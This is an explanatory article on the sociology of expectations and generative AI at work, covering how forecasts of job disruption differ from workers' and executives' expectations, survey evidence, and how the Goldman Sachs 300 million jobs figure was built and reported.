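# The sociology of expectations and AI at work: do gaps between media forecasts and workers' expectations shape adoption?

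## What the sociology of expectations studies

The sociology of expectations is a branch of science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how research and technology come about. It examines how claims about a technology's future affect people's behaviour now. Suppose a newspaper reports that AI will draft most legal contracts within five years. A law firm might stop hiring juniors, and a student might decide against law school, before anyone knows whether the report is right. If enough firms and students do the same, the legal profession changes regardless of what the software can eventually do.

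Most public argument about AI and jobs is about whether forecasts are accurate. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that almost half of US employment was at risk of computerisation. Three years later an OECD working paper concluded that mass job loss was very unlikely. *The Optimistic Blindspot*, Horváth's dissertation on Hungarian AI developers, sets the two forecasts side by side. An economist would want to know which was closer to the truth, while a sociologist of expectations would ask who quoted the 2013 figure, to whom, and what they gained from it.

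*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes a shift "from looking into the future to looking at the future". The shift means that researchers should study how people use expectations about the future in the present to raise money, coordinate with each other and cope with uncertainty. Researchers can do this without taking a position on whether AI will eliminate jobs. Accuracy still matters somewhat, because people remember failed predictions and take them into account when they judge new ones.

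### Origins

The field goes back to *Promising technology*, a Dutch doctoral thesis (Van Lente, 1993) that followed expectations at three scales: a research project inside the company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Van Lente's central claim was that promises turn into requirements, because once people accept that a technology can do something, somebody has to make it do that.

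Van Lente thought expectations were becoming more important because of what he called a "strategic turn" in industry and policy. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, explain that this turn came in the last decades of the twentieth century, when governments and firms came to see research as a source of economic growth and began to plan and manage it. They then faced many technological promises and had to decide what to do about each.

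In 2002, scholars from innovation studies, science and technology studies, economics and sociology set up the Expectations Network. Its listed interests included how expectations differ between groups such as policy makers, research scientists and consumers. The network met in Utrecht the following year, with sessions on genomics, nanotechnology, fuel cells, and electronics and computing. Except for electronics and computing, these fields had few ordinary users at the time, so people had to judge them mostly by promises. Generative AI differs because millions of people were already using it while others were forecasting its effects.

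*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) then drew the work together in a journal editorial that later writers cite as the field's overview. The central dynamic is roughly that someone promises a technology will work, the promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, and these make the technology more likely to work.

### The xenotransplantation study

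Brown and Michael's paper presents fieldwork on how expectations of xenotransplantation differed between people. Xenotransplantation is the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. They used documents going back two decades or more, interviews with researchers, surgeons, regulators and others close to the field, and focus groups with members of the public.

In the early 1990s, genetic engineering seemed about to stop the human body from rejecting pig tissue, and one leading UK company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, almost everyone looked back on those years as naive. Expectations that turned out to be wrong had also determined who sat on the regulatory body. A government regulator recalled that it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone had assumed the technology would be used for whole organs (brain-cell grafts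 were another possible use).

The interviewers then asked about newer fields such as stem cells, and people who had agreed about the past made different predictions. A kidney surgeon who admitted underestimating the obstacles with pig organs thought stem cells would "move quite quickly", reasoning that putting a pig kidney into a person is unnatural and using stem cells is not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to face the same obstacles and attributed the optimism to people needing money. Brown and Michael call remembering how the future used to look "retrospecting prospects", and using those memories to argue about the next technology "prospecting retrospects".

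To explain who is confident about a technology and who is not, Brown and Michael borrowed the "certainty trough" from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance. People who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they watch experiments go wrong, while people who only use it are much more confident. Outsiders and competitors are also uncertain, often for moral, economic or political reasons. Brown and Michael revised this account, arguing that scientists who are raising money talk like confident users, whatever they think in the laboratory, and that fewer people remain in the confident middle group as a technology disappoints.

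The evidence is thin. The paper describes it as a "small fieldwork snapshot", and the interviewees already knew how things had gone when they recalled their beliefs from ten years earlier. The study supports the idea that a person's position affects their expectations, but doesn't show how strongly. The model also doesn't apply neatly to offices. An accountant should be confident about AI as a likely user but doubtful as someone the technology might displace, and the model gives no single prediction for a person in both positions.

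### Generative AI and knowledge work

Generative AI is machine learning that produces realistic text, images, audio or code in response to an input. Knowledge work is work in which people apply specialised training to non-routine problems, as in law, journalism or software development. Generative AI reached knowledge workers abruptly on November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gained over a million users within days. In July 2023, Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*, asked workers in seven US industries what they expected of the technology. The typical tool then answered one request at a time, and the user decided what to do with the answer. By late 2026 the leading systems work as agents, which are programs that take a goal, operate other software and carry out many steps without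 being prompted for each one. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Expectations about "AI" from 2023 and 2026 are therefore partly about different things.

Sociologists were studying expectations about AI before ChatGPT was released. Vicsek (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, argued that the main expert positions on AI and employment share some faults. Experts write as if the technology acts by itself, polarise the debate, and obscure how uncertain the outcome is. Vicsek worried that this closes off other possible futures of work by making them harder to discuss. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asked why pessimistic stories of disruption do so well in the media, where promises about AI reach far more people than the researchers and funders whom the field had mostly studied. Both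 works examine the power of visions, but neither establishes how much any particular firm or worker changed what they did because of one.

### Basic terms

An **expectation** is a statement or belief about a technology's future that people use when deciding what to do now. It doesn't have to be probable, or even sincere. The economic sociologist Jens Beckert uses the term "fictional expectations" for the plausible stories people act on when real uncertainty prevents them from calculating the outcome. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) extends this idea to AI and adds that such fictions can come back into use after they have faded.

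Borup and Konrad add that an expectation often includes a script, a set of roles for people to play. The workers in the 2023 study mostly expected generative AI to do menial work under human review. Their prediction about the software therefore also included a role for people, as reviewers.

A **collective expectation** is one that people treat as generally held and must respond to, whether or not they believe it themselves. For example, a chief executive who privately thinks AI agents are overrated may still write a strategy for deploying them because the board has read that every competitor is doing so and asks for one. In *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, a talk on fuel cells, Konrad and Ruef (2007) listed several reasons why organisations follow a common agenda. Some see real potential, while others are adapting to what looks inevitable, free-riding on other people's efforts, or protecting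 their image. Consultants have a special role in their account, because a market forecast looks objective and gives everyone the same number to cite. Konrad and Ruef also allow a collective expectation to be contested as well as shared, which leaves open how much agreement is needed for an expectation to count as collective.

**Performativity** is the capacity of a description or forecast to change the thing it describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts how Michel Callon and MacKenzie used the term in economics for theories and models that help create the markets they are supposed to measure. Pessimistic forecasts can be performative too. When the biotechnology researcher in Brown and Michael's study predicted trouble for stem cells, the prediction made it a little harder for their promoters to win allies. But forecasts do not always have such effects. Brown and Michael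 insist on distinguishing representations of the future from their actual effects, and remark that "the past is littered with failed futures".

**Adoption** is an organisation's decision to deploy AI, and **use** is what its workers do with it. A bank can buy an assistant for all its staff and find that half of them never open it. Employees also sometimes use a chatbot on their own accounts before their employer has decided whether to deploy AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* includes the claim that adoption depends less on the objective state of affairs than on how people interpret an innovation in light of their own situation. If this is right, managers and staff may interpret the same software very differently, and the number of licences will be a poor measure of use.

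### Hopes, forecasts, plans and imaginaries

People often use "expectation" loosely for several things that are worth keeping apart.

A hope is about what someone wants to happen. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist Autor (2024) argued that AI offers an opportunity to extend expertise to more workers. One can hope for this while thinking it unlikely. It becomes an expectation in the sense used here when, say, a nursing college redesigns its courses on the assumption that it will happen.

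A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a number and a date so that someone can check it later. For example, Briggs and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about two-thirds of US occupations may see disruption in how workers do their work, a widely quoted figure that Woodruff and colleagues cite. The estimate is about changed work, but readers can easily think it is about lost jobs. Elon Musk's remark to the UK prime minister that "there will come a point where no job is needed" is a much weaker forecast because it has no date. In the sociology of expectations, a forecast that nobody acts on isn't an expectation, even if it proves accurate.

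A plan commits money, people and dates, as when an insurer budgets for an AI claims assistant in every office by June. The plan rests on people's expectations, which may be less definite than its schedule. *The revolution is conditional?* (2020), a study of hydrogen fuel cells in five European countries, compares formal visions such as roadmaps with the informal expectations of individuals. The individuals typically attached conditions to what they expected, and these concerned policy and society as well as the technology. An insurance manager might likewise expect the assistant by June only if the regulator agrees and the staff accept it, but a budget can easily leave those conditions out.

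A sociotechnical imaginary is much larger. It is a shared vision of a desirable society built on technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in 2009 to describe national science policies. In 2015 Jasanoff widened it to cover corporations, social movements and professions as well, according to *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers on the subject by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne. That year she defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit and more tied to particular issues and goals. For AI at work, an example would be the vision of a society in which machines do the toil and people work mainly to express themselves.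 Horváth finds versions of this vision throughout the utopias of past centuries.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) treats the imaginary as the overall vision and expectations as the specific claims that make it credible. Barkett applies this distinction to two essays from late 2024 by the heads of AI companies, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The essays differ greatly in length and tone, but both present advanced AI as historically inevitable and the companies building it as indispensable, leaving little room for a future in which somebody else decides the pace. Barkett accepts that chief executives write this way partly to please investors and regulators, but thinks such essays also help to create the authority with which the executives speak.

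Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays can't establish how audiences received them. An imaginary is by definition collectively held, so the study shows only that two companies proposed one. It doesn't show whether office workers share it, and the 2023 workshops give some reason to doubt that they do.

### Does the gap itself matter?

If executives, journalists and workers expect different things of AI, does the gap between their expectations affect what happens, beyond the effect of each group's expectations?

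This is easier to see with a little notation. Let E be how much a firm's executives expect AI to take over, and W how much its workers expect it to. Suppose the amount of AI use in the firm, Y, follows

Y = a + bE + cW

where a, b and c are fixed numbers. Here the gap adds nothing. Anyone who knows E and W can already work out Y, and subtracting one from the other gives no new information. For the gap to matter in its own right, the effect of one group's expectation has to depend on what the other group expects.

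For example, executives at an insurer might expect AI agents to handle most claims, and so cut the claims team. If the remaining staff expect the same, they reorganise their work around the agents. But if they expect the agents to be useful only for menial tasks, they do the rest by hand and fall behind. The backlog comes from the combination of expectations, since the insurer might well have avoided it if the staff had expected more of the agents or the executives had expected less.

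Executives control the budget and can order people to use the software. In that case workers' expectations may hardly matter, and the gap may have few consequences. Konrad and Ruef ended their 2007 talk with several questions about new uses of information technology, including what happens when different groups perceive the same concept differently, which they left unanswered. Answering it for AI requires evidence on executives and workers in the same organisations, and a record of what those organisations then did.

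## The gap between forecasts of disruption and what workers expected

Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Woodruff and colleagues found that knowledge workers expected much less disruption than newspapers and consultancies were predicting. Later surveys measured what executives and employees expect, but their results are less consistent.

### The 2023 workshops

Woodruff and colleagues recruited 54 people from advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health care and software development, industries that economists expected generative AI to affect substantially. Each industry had one workshop of seven or eight people, in New York City, Columbus (Ohio) or Oakland (California). All participants had worked in their industry for at least two years. About half held jobs central to their industry, such as teacher, reporter or attorney, and the rest had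 more specialised jobs, such as fact checker or paralegal.

Each workshop lasted three hours. A researcher first taught the group about generative AI for about 40 minutes, half of which was spent on questions. Participants then filled in "change cards", describing an important change that could happen in their industry in the next one to two years, who would feel it, whether generative AI was driving it, and how they felt about it. Next, each person drafted a policy for the use of generative AI in their industry and presented it to the others. The workshops produced 140 cards and 54 policies, and four researchers sorted what participants had said into themes.

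The changes on the cards didn't have to involve AI, and many participants said that something else mattered more. Therapists, for instance, expected the wider legalisation of psychedelics to transform their field.

### Three narratives

Woodruff and colleagues contrast the participants' dominant view, which they call the effort-saving tool narrative, with two others. In the dominant view, AI does menial work, people check it, and a few kinds of job disappear while most remain. The transformative narrative appears in reports by consultancies, think tanks and academics, who estimate how many tasks or jobs AI could automate and usually give a range with a very high upper end. The sensationalized narrative appears in much news and social media and consists of dramatic claims that AI will replace human labour, often with misleading use of the consultancies' figures. In the law workshop, one participant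 cited a forecast of 300 million lost jobs and another replied that this would lay off the whole of the US, though the figure was global.

Woodruff and colleagues drew the effort-saving tool narrative from the workshop transcripts, but they put the other two together from their reading and didn't count how often newspapers predicted mass job loss. The gap they report is therefore between what 54 people said and their own impression of a large and varied literature. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, did count for an earlier period. Of the 208 articles about AI they examined in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, only five mentioned fears of massive job losses. Coverage of AI rose steeply after ChatGPT and its content may well have changed, so this number can't stand for 2023, but it is a reason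 for caution about what "the media" predicted.

### What the participants expected

Participants were glad to give AI tedious work such as release notes, routine social media posts and lesson plans. A mental health worker who hated taking notes would "cry for joy" if AI could help. They didn't want AI to make decisions, set strategy or replace human relationships. In every workshop, people thought somebody would have to check most or all of the output. They expected to rely on existing procedures, such as code review in software or a lawyer reading a paralegal's draft, and few asked whether such checking works.

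Some participants proposed specific policies. One, who worked in advertising, wanted staff to train for AI as they would for a driving licence. Another proposed that humans should create at least 80% of everything on a company's site.

Participants did expect job losses, mostly in lower-level jobs. Help-desk staff, legal assistants and product photographers seemed most at risk. A software developer who had started on a help desk, without studying computing, was sad that others might lose this way into the field. But many participants thought their own jobs were fairly safe, because they didn't expect AI to become good enough to replace people like them during their careers.

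The amount of disruption workers expected varied a lot by industry. Woodruff and colleagues placed mental health care at the low end, followed by education, law, journalism, business communications and advertising, with software development at the top. The developers expected AI to change most of their work, eliminate many entry-level roles and even write production-ready code at serious software companies, which is close to the transformative narrative. The claim that workers expected little disruption therefore fits the therapists and teachers much better than the developers.

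A few people also disagreed with those around them. A communications executive said that colleagues in Bangalore were considering bots instead of hiring people, and thought AI would affect entire industries. One journalist wrote on a change card that writers could become obsolete and that a career change might come soon. Another, who had watched media companies lay people off for a "pivot to video" and reverse course a year later, thought the predictions about ChatGPT were exaggerated but "probably like 60% of the way there". A software developer, who had entered the field partly to double or triple her salary, worried that in a few years everyone would have her skills.

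### Four forces that AI might amplify

Participants were often more worried about trends that had begun before generative AI. Woodruff and colleagues group these trends into four "social forces", and participants expected AI to worsen each one.

Deskilling was the concern most closely tied to pay and jobs. One therapist saw BetterHelp, an online therapy service, as the biggest threat to his livelihood and called it the "Uberfication" of mental health care. Participants could imagine such services using AI to suggest replies for less-trained staff to pass on to clients. Lawyers and journalists already saw permanent jobs becoming freelance, and some participants thought AI would replace freelancers first because they have fewer legal protections.

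Dehumanization covered the loss of both human contact and enjoyment. A journalist who took photographs liked holding the camera and framing the picture, and generating an image involves neither. The developer who worried about her skills thought that her boyfriend, who made furniture, might soon be the breadwinner.

On disconnection, therapists feared that lonely people would turn to chatbots and end up lonelier. Journalists who already did many interviews over Zoom expected to become even more removed from events. The fear of disinformation covered deepfakes, propaganda and who owns the press. One journalist imagined a billionaire buying a newspaper, firing the entire newsroom and running the paper with AI.

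These worries make the participants look less complacent. Suppose an online therapy company uses AI so that lower-paid staff can handle more patients, and therapists' pay falls. A consultancy would call this disruption by AI, while a therapist in Oakland might blame the company, even if both had predicted the same fall in pay. Some of the gap between workers and forecasters may therefore be a disagreement about causes.

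### How much the workshops can show

The study had only one group per industry, so a discussion among eight people in Columbus is weak evidence about lawyers in general, as Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge.

Google's part in the study is a bigger concern. Most of the researchers worked there, participants knew that Google was involved, and staff watched the sessions from another room or remotely. The researchers also taught participants about generative AI shortly before asking what it would do. The lesson covered fifteen ideas, including that generative AI can invent facts while seeming confident, often writes generic text, is limited to remixing its training data, and is useful for brainstorming. This was a reasonable account of the tools of 2023, but it also came close to describing an effort-saving tool that needs human review. Asking participants to write a policy for using AI may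 have pushed them toward that view too, since a policy assumes that people will remain in charge. The researchers accept that their teaching and activities may have influenced the answers. However, almost all participants had already heard of generative AI, and many had used it.

Different time horizons may also explain part of the gap. The change cards covered one to two years, whereas Briggs and colleagues' forecast of productivity gains from generative AI covered ten. Someone could expect little to change by 2025 and a great deal by 2033 without contradicting that forecast. This can't explain everything, because some participants were thinking of their whole careers and still felt safe.

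Woodruff and colleagues ask whether the workers lacked imagination or knew something about their industries that the forecasters had missed. They also ask how to make workers more aware of the narrative that AI will be transformative, so that they can take a better-informed part in decisions about it. A sociologist of expectations would add that raising this awareness spreads the forecast to the people whose behaviour could help make it true.

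### Journalists and copywriters in Budapest

In April and May 2023, a few months before the US workshops, Vicsek, Pinter and Bauer (2024) interviewed 15 journalists and 15 copywriters in Hungary for *Shifting Job Expectations in the Era of Generative AI Hype*. They wanted to know what these people expected and what had shaped their expectations.

Before ChatGPT, most of the interviewees thought of automation as a problem for manual workers. News coverage then alarmed them, which raised their expectations of disruption, and encouraged them to try the chatbot. They were relieved to find it less capable than they had feared, and their expectations fell. They still expected more disruption than they had before ChatGPT, because they now thought AI could affect creative office work fairly soon.

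The interviewees compared AI with social media and smartphones, to which their professions had adapted, rather than the industrial revolution. They also tended to assume that AI's current faults would last. Journalists especially mentioned hallucinations, the false statements that a chatbot presents as fact, and one couldn't imagine AI replacing human creativity "even in 15 years". Yet most interviewees were probably judging by the original ChatGPT, since GPT-4, a more accurate model, had only just come out. Some of their reasons were specific to Hungary, since the chatbot's Hungarian was poor and media companies there had little money to spend on AI.

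The interviewees were also more confident about themselves than about their colleagues. Vicsek, Pinter and Bauer suggest that this may be a form of optimism bias, the tendency to believe that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. All the interviewees thought AI was mainly a problem for junior staff, but none considered themselves junior, even those with less than four years' experience. They stressed the importance of learning new skills, but only a few were learning any. This doesn't prove that any particular interviewee was wrong, since some may have been unusually good at their jobs. But a national survey that Vicsek, Pinter and Bauer cite shows a similar pattern. In September 2023, 58% of Hungarian adults agreed that AI would replace the work of many people, but only 8% of those in work feared for their own jobs. Another 20% thought losing their job to AI was realistic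 but weren't afraid of it.

These interviews have the same weakness as Brown and Michael's study of xenotransplantation, because people were recalling what they used to believe. They are still a useful check on the US workshops. A Hungarian research grant paid for them and the results were similar, so Google's involvement probably doesn't fully explain what the American workers said.

### Executives and employees

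In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) studied expectations on a much larger scale. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked the executives how AI had affected employment and productivity at their own firms over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. In December they put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees. The average US answers were as follows:

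| Effect of AI at own firm | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
| Employment, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Sales per employee, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |

Employees' and executives' expectations for future employment differ by about 1.6 percentage points, and the two groups disagree about whether it will rise or fall. Employees also think AI has already added some jobs at their firms, while executives think it has made almost no difference, so the two groups may be seeing different things at work as well as making different predictions. When Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the UK firms that expected cuts how they would make them, the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Employees can easily overlook reduced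 hiring because they never meet the people the firm decided not to hire.

The averages are approximate because respondents chose between five answers, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted every large change (more than 5%) as 7.5% and every small one as 2.5%. Across the four countries, 18% of firms expected a small cut and 8% a large one. The small cuts contribute 0.18 × −2.5 = −0.45 to the average and the large ones 0.08 × −7.5 = −0.60, and firms that expected growth raise the total to about −0.7%. If the firms expecting large cuts expected cuts of 20%, the average would be about −1.7%.

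Most executives (63%) expected no effect on employment. UK executives expected an average cut of 1.4%, while the German and Australian averages were close to zero. Yotzov and colleagues asked only US employees about jobs, so we can't tell from this survey whether a similar gap exists in Germany.

In the US and UK panels, executives have forecast their own firm's employment a year ahead fairly accurately, but predicting what a new technology will do over three years is harder. The employees came from a separate survey, not from the executives' firms, so the results don't show whether executives and employees at the same firm disagree.

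### Fear of losing one's own job

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers how likely they were to lose their own jobs because of generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

Most people's estimates were far from the average. Among non-users, 53% put the risk below 5%, while a minority with much higher estimates raised the average. Among users, 40% put it below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

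Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, but they didn't ask everyone about job loss. They left the question out of the first wave, asked only people who used AI at work in each of the next four waves, and asked all respondents in the last wave, in March 2026. So only the last wave can provide an average for the whole workforce, and a single wave can't show whether fear was rising or falling.

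People who used AI more were more afraid. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, ten extra hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 points higher. The more fearful half of users were more likely than the less fearful half to use AI for programming (17% versus 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% versus 49%). Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from experience how replaceable they are. Programmers see AI do the central part of their job, while people who use it to draft emails see a helpful assistant.

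In Budapest, by contrast, trying ChatGPT had calmed people down. The tools improved greatly between the two studies, and trying a tool a few times doesn't teach people the same things as using it for hours every week. The studies also differ in design, since the Hungarian interviewees described how their own views had changed, whereas Hartley and colleagues compared different people. Perhaps some workers who already feel threatened use AI more to keep up.

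Hartley and colleagues then checked whether the occupations most exposed to AI had actually suffered. Their model is

y(o,t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β × D(o) × Post(t) + ε(o,t)

where y is an outcome for occupation o in month t, such as the logarithm of the number of job postings. The term α captures lasting differences between occupations, and δ captures anything that affects all occupations in a given month, such as a recession. D is the amount of AI use that the researchers would predict from the occupation's tasks. Post is 1 from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 0 before that, and ε is random error. So β measures whether highly exposed occupations did worse than less exposed ones once ChatGPT was available.

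Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of predicted AI use on an occupation's job postings or on the rate at which its workers became unemployed. An occupation with ten points more predicted AI use had 2.7% fewer postings and a monthly unemployment-entry rate 0.14 points higher, but both differences could easily be chance. They conclude that the fears have not come true so far and that the data rule out anything like mass displacement.

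The data still can't exclude smaller effects, such as an 8% fall in postings or a rise of 0.37 points in a monthly unemployment rate, a third above its normal level of about 1.1%. One version of the analysis did find a significant fall in postings, of 11%. It used a measure of exposure from the AI company Anthropic that draws largely on how people use AI. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI. The model also compares occupations only with each other, so it would miss the effect if AI reduced hiring equally in all of them. The postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in late 2025, while the people who answered in March 2026 were making predictions up to 2028.

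### Expecting growth and fearing for one's job

US employees expect AI to add a few jobs at their firms, while US workers on average see a one-in-five chance of losing their own jobs to it. Both expectations can be correct, because a firm can add more jobs than it cuts. For example, a bank with 1,000 staff might replace 25 clerks with AI and hire 30 people to run the systems, which would increase its workforce by 0.5%.

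The size of the numbers is harder to explain. If everyone at the bank really had a 20% risk, the bank would dismiss 200 people because of AI and have to hire 205 others to grow by 0.5%. Few employees can have had this in mind. The way the researchers measured expectations explains part of the size. An employee who expects the firm to halve its staff counts as −7.5% in Yotzov and colleagues' average, whereas someone certain of losing their job counts as 100% in Hartley and colleagues' average. Some people may also give a percentage to express worry rather than to make a forecast. In a 2024 New York Fed survey that Hartley and colleagues cite, US workers put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13% on average. That would be about 24% over two years if the risk stayed constant. Taken literally, these figures would mean that AI accounts for most of the job loss that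 workers expect.

The samples also differ. The employees Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were wage and salary workers aged 20 to 64, while Hartley and colleagues included people over 65. Neither study reports both answers for the same people, so it is unclear how many of those who expect their employer to grow are also afraid for themselves.

### Which gaps have narrowed

There are thus several gaps, and they haven't all moved the same way.

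The gap between workers' expectations and the dramatic forecasts has probably narrowed, mainly because workers have become more worried. The Hungarian interviewees recalled having almost no concern at first and later expecting some change in their professions. Many participants in the 2023 workshops felt personally safe, while by 2026 the average US worker saw a substantial risk. The narrowing isn't certain because Woodruff and colleagues never asked anyone for a percentage, and the journalist who was thinking of changing careers might have given a high one even in 2023.

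There is no evidence that executives' and employees' expectations have moved closer together. In early 2025, UK executives expected, on average, that AI would cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a cut of 1.4%. The gap widened if employees' views stayed the same, but Yotzov and colleagues asked employees about this only once, and in a different country. The executives still predicted far smaller changes than those in the sensationalized narrative. Most expected no effect on employment at their own firms, so their views were in some ways closer to those of the 2023 workshop participants.

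At the end of 2025, workers still feared far more job losses than had occurred. Hartley and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether workers are correctly predicting future losses or misreading their own experience with the technology.

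## Promissory narratives: how a forecast about jobs creates obligations

A **promissory narrative** is a public account of what a technology will do that asks for money, support or preparation in advance. For example, a founder might tell investors that AI will do all routine bookkeeping by 2030 and ask for $20 million to build the software. The investors have to decide before anyone can check the claim. A minister who makes the same prediction and asks colleges to retrain bookkeepers now is also using a promissory narrative, but is asking for preparation rather than money.

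The definition depends on what speakers ask for, not on what they believe. A liar says something they think is false in order to deceive, whereas the founder may believe every word. An advertisement usually concerns an existing product that customers can try, while the founder's investors are paying for software that nobody has written. A statistics office making a neutral forecast might project the number of bookkeepers in 2030 without asking anyone for anything.

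Whether a forecast is promissory depends partly on who is using it. If the founder puts the statistics office's neutral projection on a slide, it becomes part of a request for money, even though its wording hasn't changed.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip worked out the mechanism in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), which developed a case from van Lente's thesis. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and blocks others. Engineers use membranes to desalinate water, clean blood in artificial kidneys and separate gases. Van Lente and Rip traced how people came to treat this work as a single promising field, "membrane technology", and how a real field then grew under that name.

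The process starts when somebody makes a promise, for example that membranes will save industry a lot of energy. Vagueness helps at this stage, because a water company and a maker of medical equipment can both see a possible benefit for themselves.

Other people then have to take a position. A chemical company that keeps hearing about membranes from suppliers, competitors and civil servants may still decide not to invest, but it now needs a reason for that decision.

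If enough researchers, firms and funders respond to a promise, they come to share a rough agenda of problems to solve, and somebody sets up a programme with a budget. Joly and Le Renard (2021), writing about genetics and nuclear energy, similarly argue that promises present a new technology as necessary or highly desirable and coordinate the expectations of the many people who sign up.

The promise then becomes a requirement. A researcher who won a grant by saying that membranes could separate two gases cheaply has to produce one that does, and the funder can ask why it isn't working yet. Van Lente later named this last step in the subtitle of a chapter, "Forceful Futures: From Promise to Requirement" (2000). Requirements are usually more specific than the promises they come from. Meeting a requirement gives the researcher grounds for a new promise, so the process can repeat.

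Many promises never reach this stage. Some promises about nanotechnology were so open-ended that companies didn't know what customers would eventually want, and each waited for somebody else to invest first.

### What the 300 million figure measured

The best-known number in the debate about generative AI and jobs is the investment bank Goldman Sachs's estimate that the technology could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published it on March 26, 2023, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which is also the source of the two-thirds estimate that Woodruff and colleagues cite.

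The economists began with O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in over 900 occupations. It groups work into 39 kinds of activity, and they judged that generative AI could do 13 of them, such as processing information and performing administrative activities. O*NET also rates difficulty from 1 to 7. They assumed AI could manage tasks up to level 4, such as checking a complicated insurance claim against a policy, but not harder ones, such as ruling on a complicated motion in court (level 6). They assumed no automation in jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour.

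This gave them the share of each occupation's work that AI could do, with more important and complex tasks counting for more. They then added up the shares across the workforce:

J = Σ N(o) × s(o)

where N(o) is the number of people in occupation o, s(o) is the share of their work exposed to AI, and J is the total in full-time jobs. For US legal work, s was 44%. A law office with 100 staff would therefore add 44 jobs to the total even if it kept all 100 people and gave them other things to do.

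The result was about a quarter of all US work. The economists then extended the method to other countries, assuming no effect on farming in emerging economies, and arrived at 18% of work worldwide and the 300 million figure.

They made a separate, much smaller estimate of how many workers AI might replace. For illustration, they assumed that AI would replace a worker if it could do at least half of the job, and would otherwise assist the worker or leave them unaffected. On that assumption, AI would replace 7% of US employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The 50% threshold was a guess, and a different one would have changed the 7% considerably. They also expected most displaced workers to find new jobs eventually.

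All these estimates held only if AI "delivers on its promised capabilities". Hatzius and colleagues took the capabilities that developers were promising, added some judgement about likely uses, and calculated what would follow for employment. They hadn't tested whether AI could do the tasks. They considered the outcome so uncertain that they left it out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

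### How the press carried it

Within three days, some coverage had replaced "exposed to automation" with more alarming wording. CTV News' *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI* stayed fairly close to the original, saying that jobs "could be automated in some way". BBC News reported that AI could "replace the equivalent" of 300 million full-time jobs, and The Financial Gazette in Zimbabwe reprinted the article as *AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs*. On March 29 SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, ran the headline "300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?" and said the economists predicted the jobs "could be eliminated". Further down, the same page reproduced CNN's milder wording.

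Journalists weren't entirely to blame. Hatzius and colleagues wrote in their summary that AI could "substitute up to one-fourth of current work", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean a quarter of workers. Some intermediaries were careful. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) kept the word "exposed" when it repeated the figure, and mentioned that new jobs had historically made up for those lost to automation. But it attributed the exposure to ChatGPT, whereas the economists had meant generative AI in general.

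In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied how British journalists handle expectations of AI. They identified two techniques, choosing sources and offering comparisons. Journalists can't observe the future, so their choice of whom to quote largely determines which future readers hear about. Comparisons help readers picture a technology by likening it to something familiar.

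Two quotations made the BBC's report on the 300 million jobs forecast more cautious than its headline. Carl Frey, whose own 2013 forecast had caused a similar stir, said there was "no way of knowing" how many jobs generative AI would replace. Torsten Bell, the head of a think tank, advised taking all firm predictions with "a very large pinch of salt".

Frey then compared generative AI to satellite navigation and Uber, which made it less valuable to know every street in London. According to Frey's research, incumbent drivers' wages fell by about 10%, but the number of drivers didn't fall. A journalist who pictures AI this way would worry about pay. Hatzius and colleagues had compared AI to the electric motor and the personal computer, whose productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, once about half of US businesses had adopted them. A reader who accepts that comparison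 will expect higher output, but may expect it to take years.

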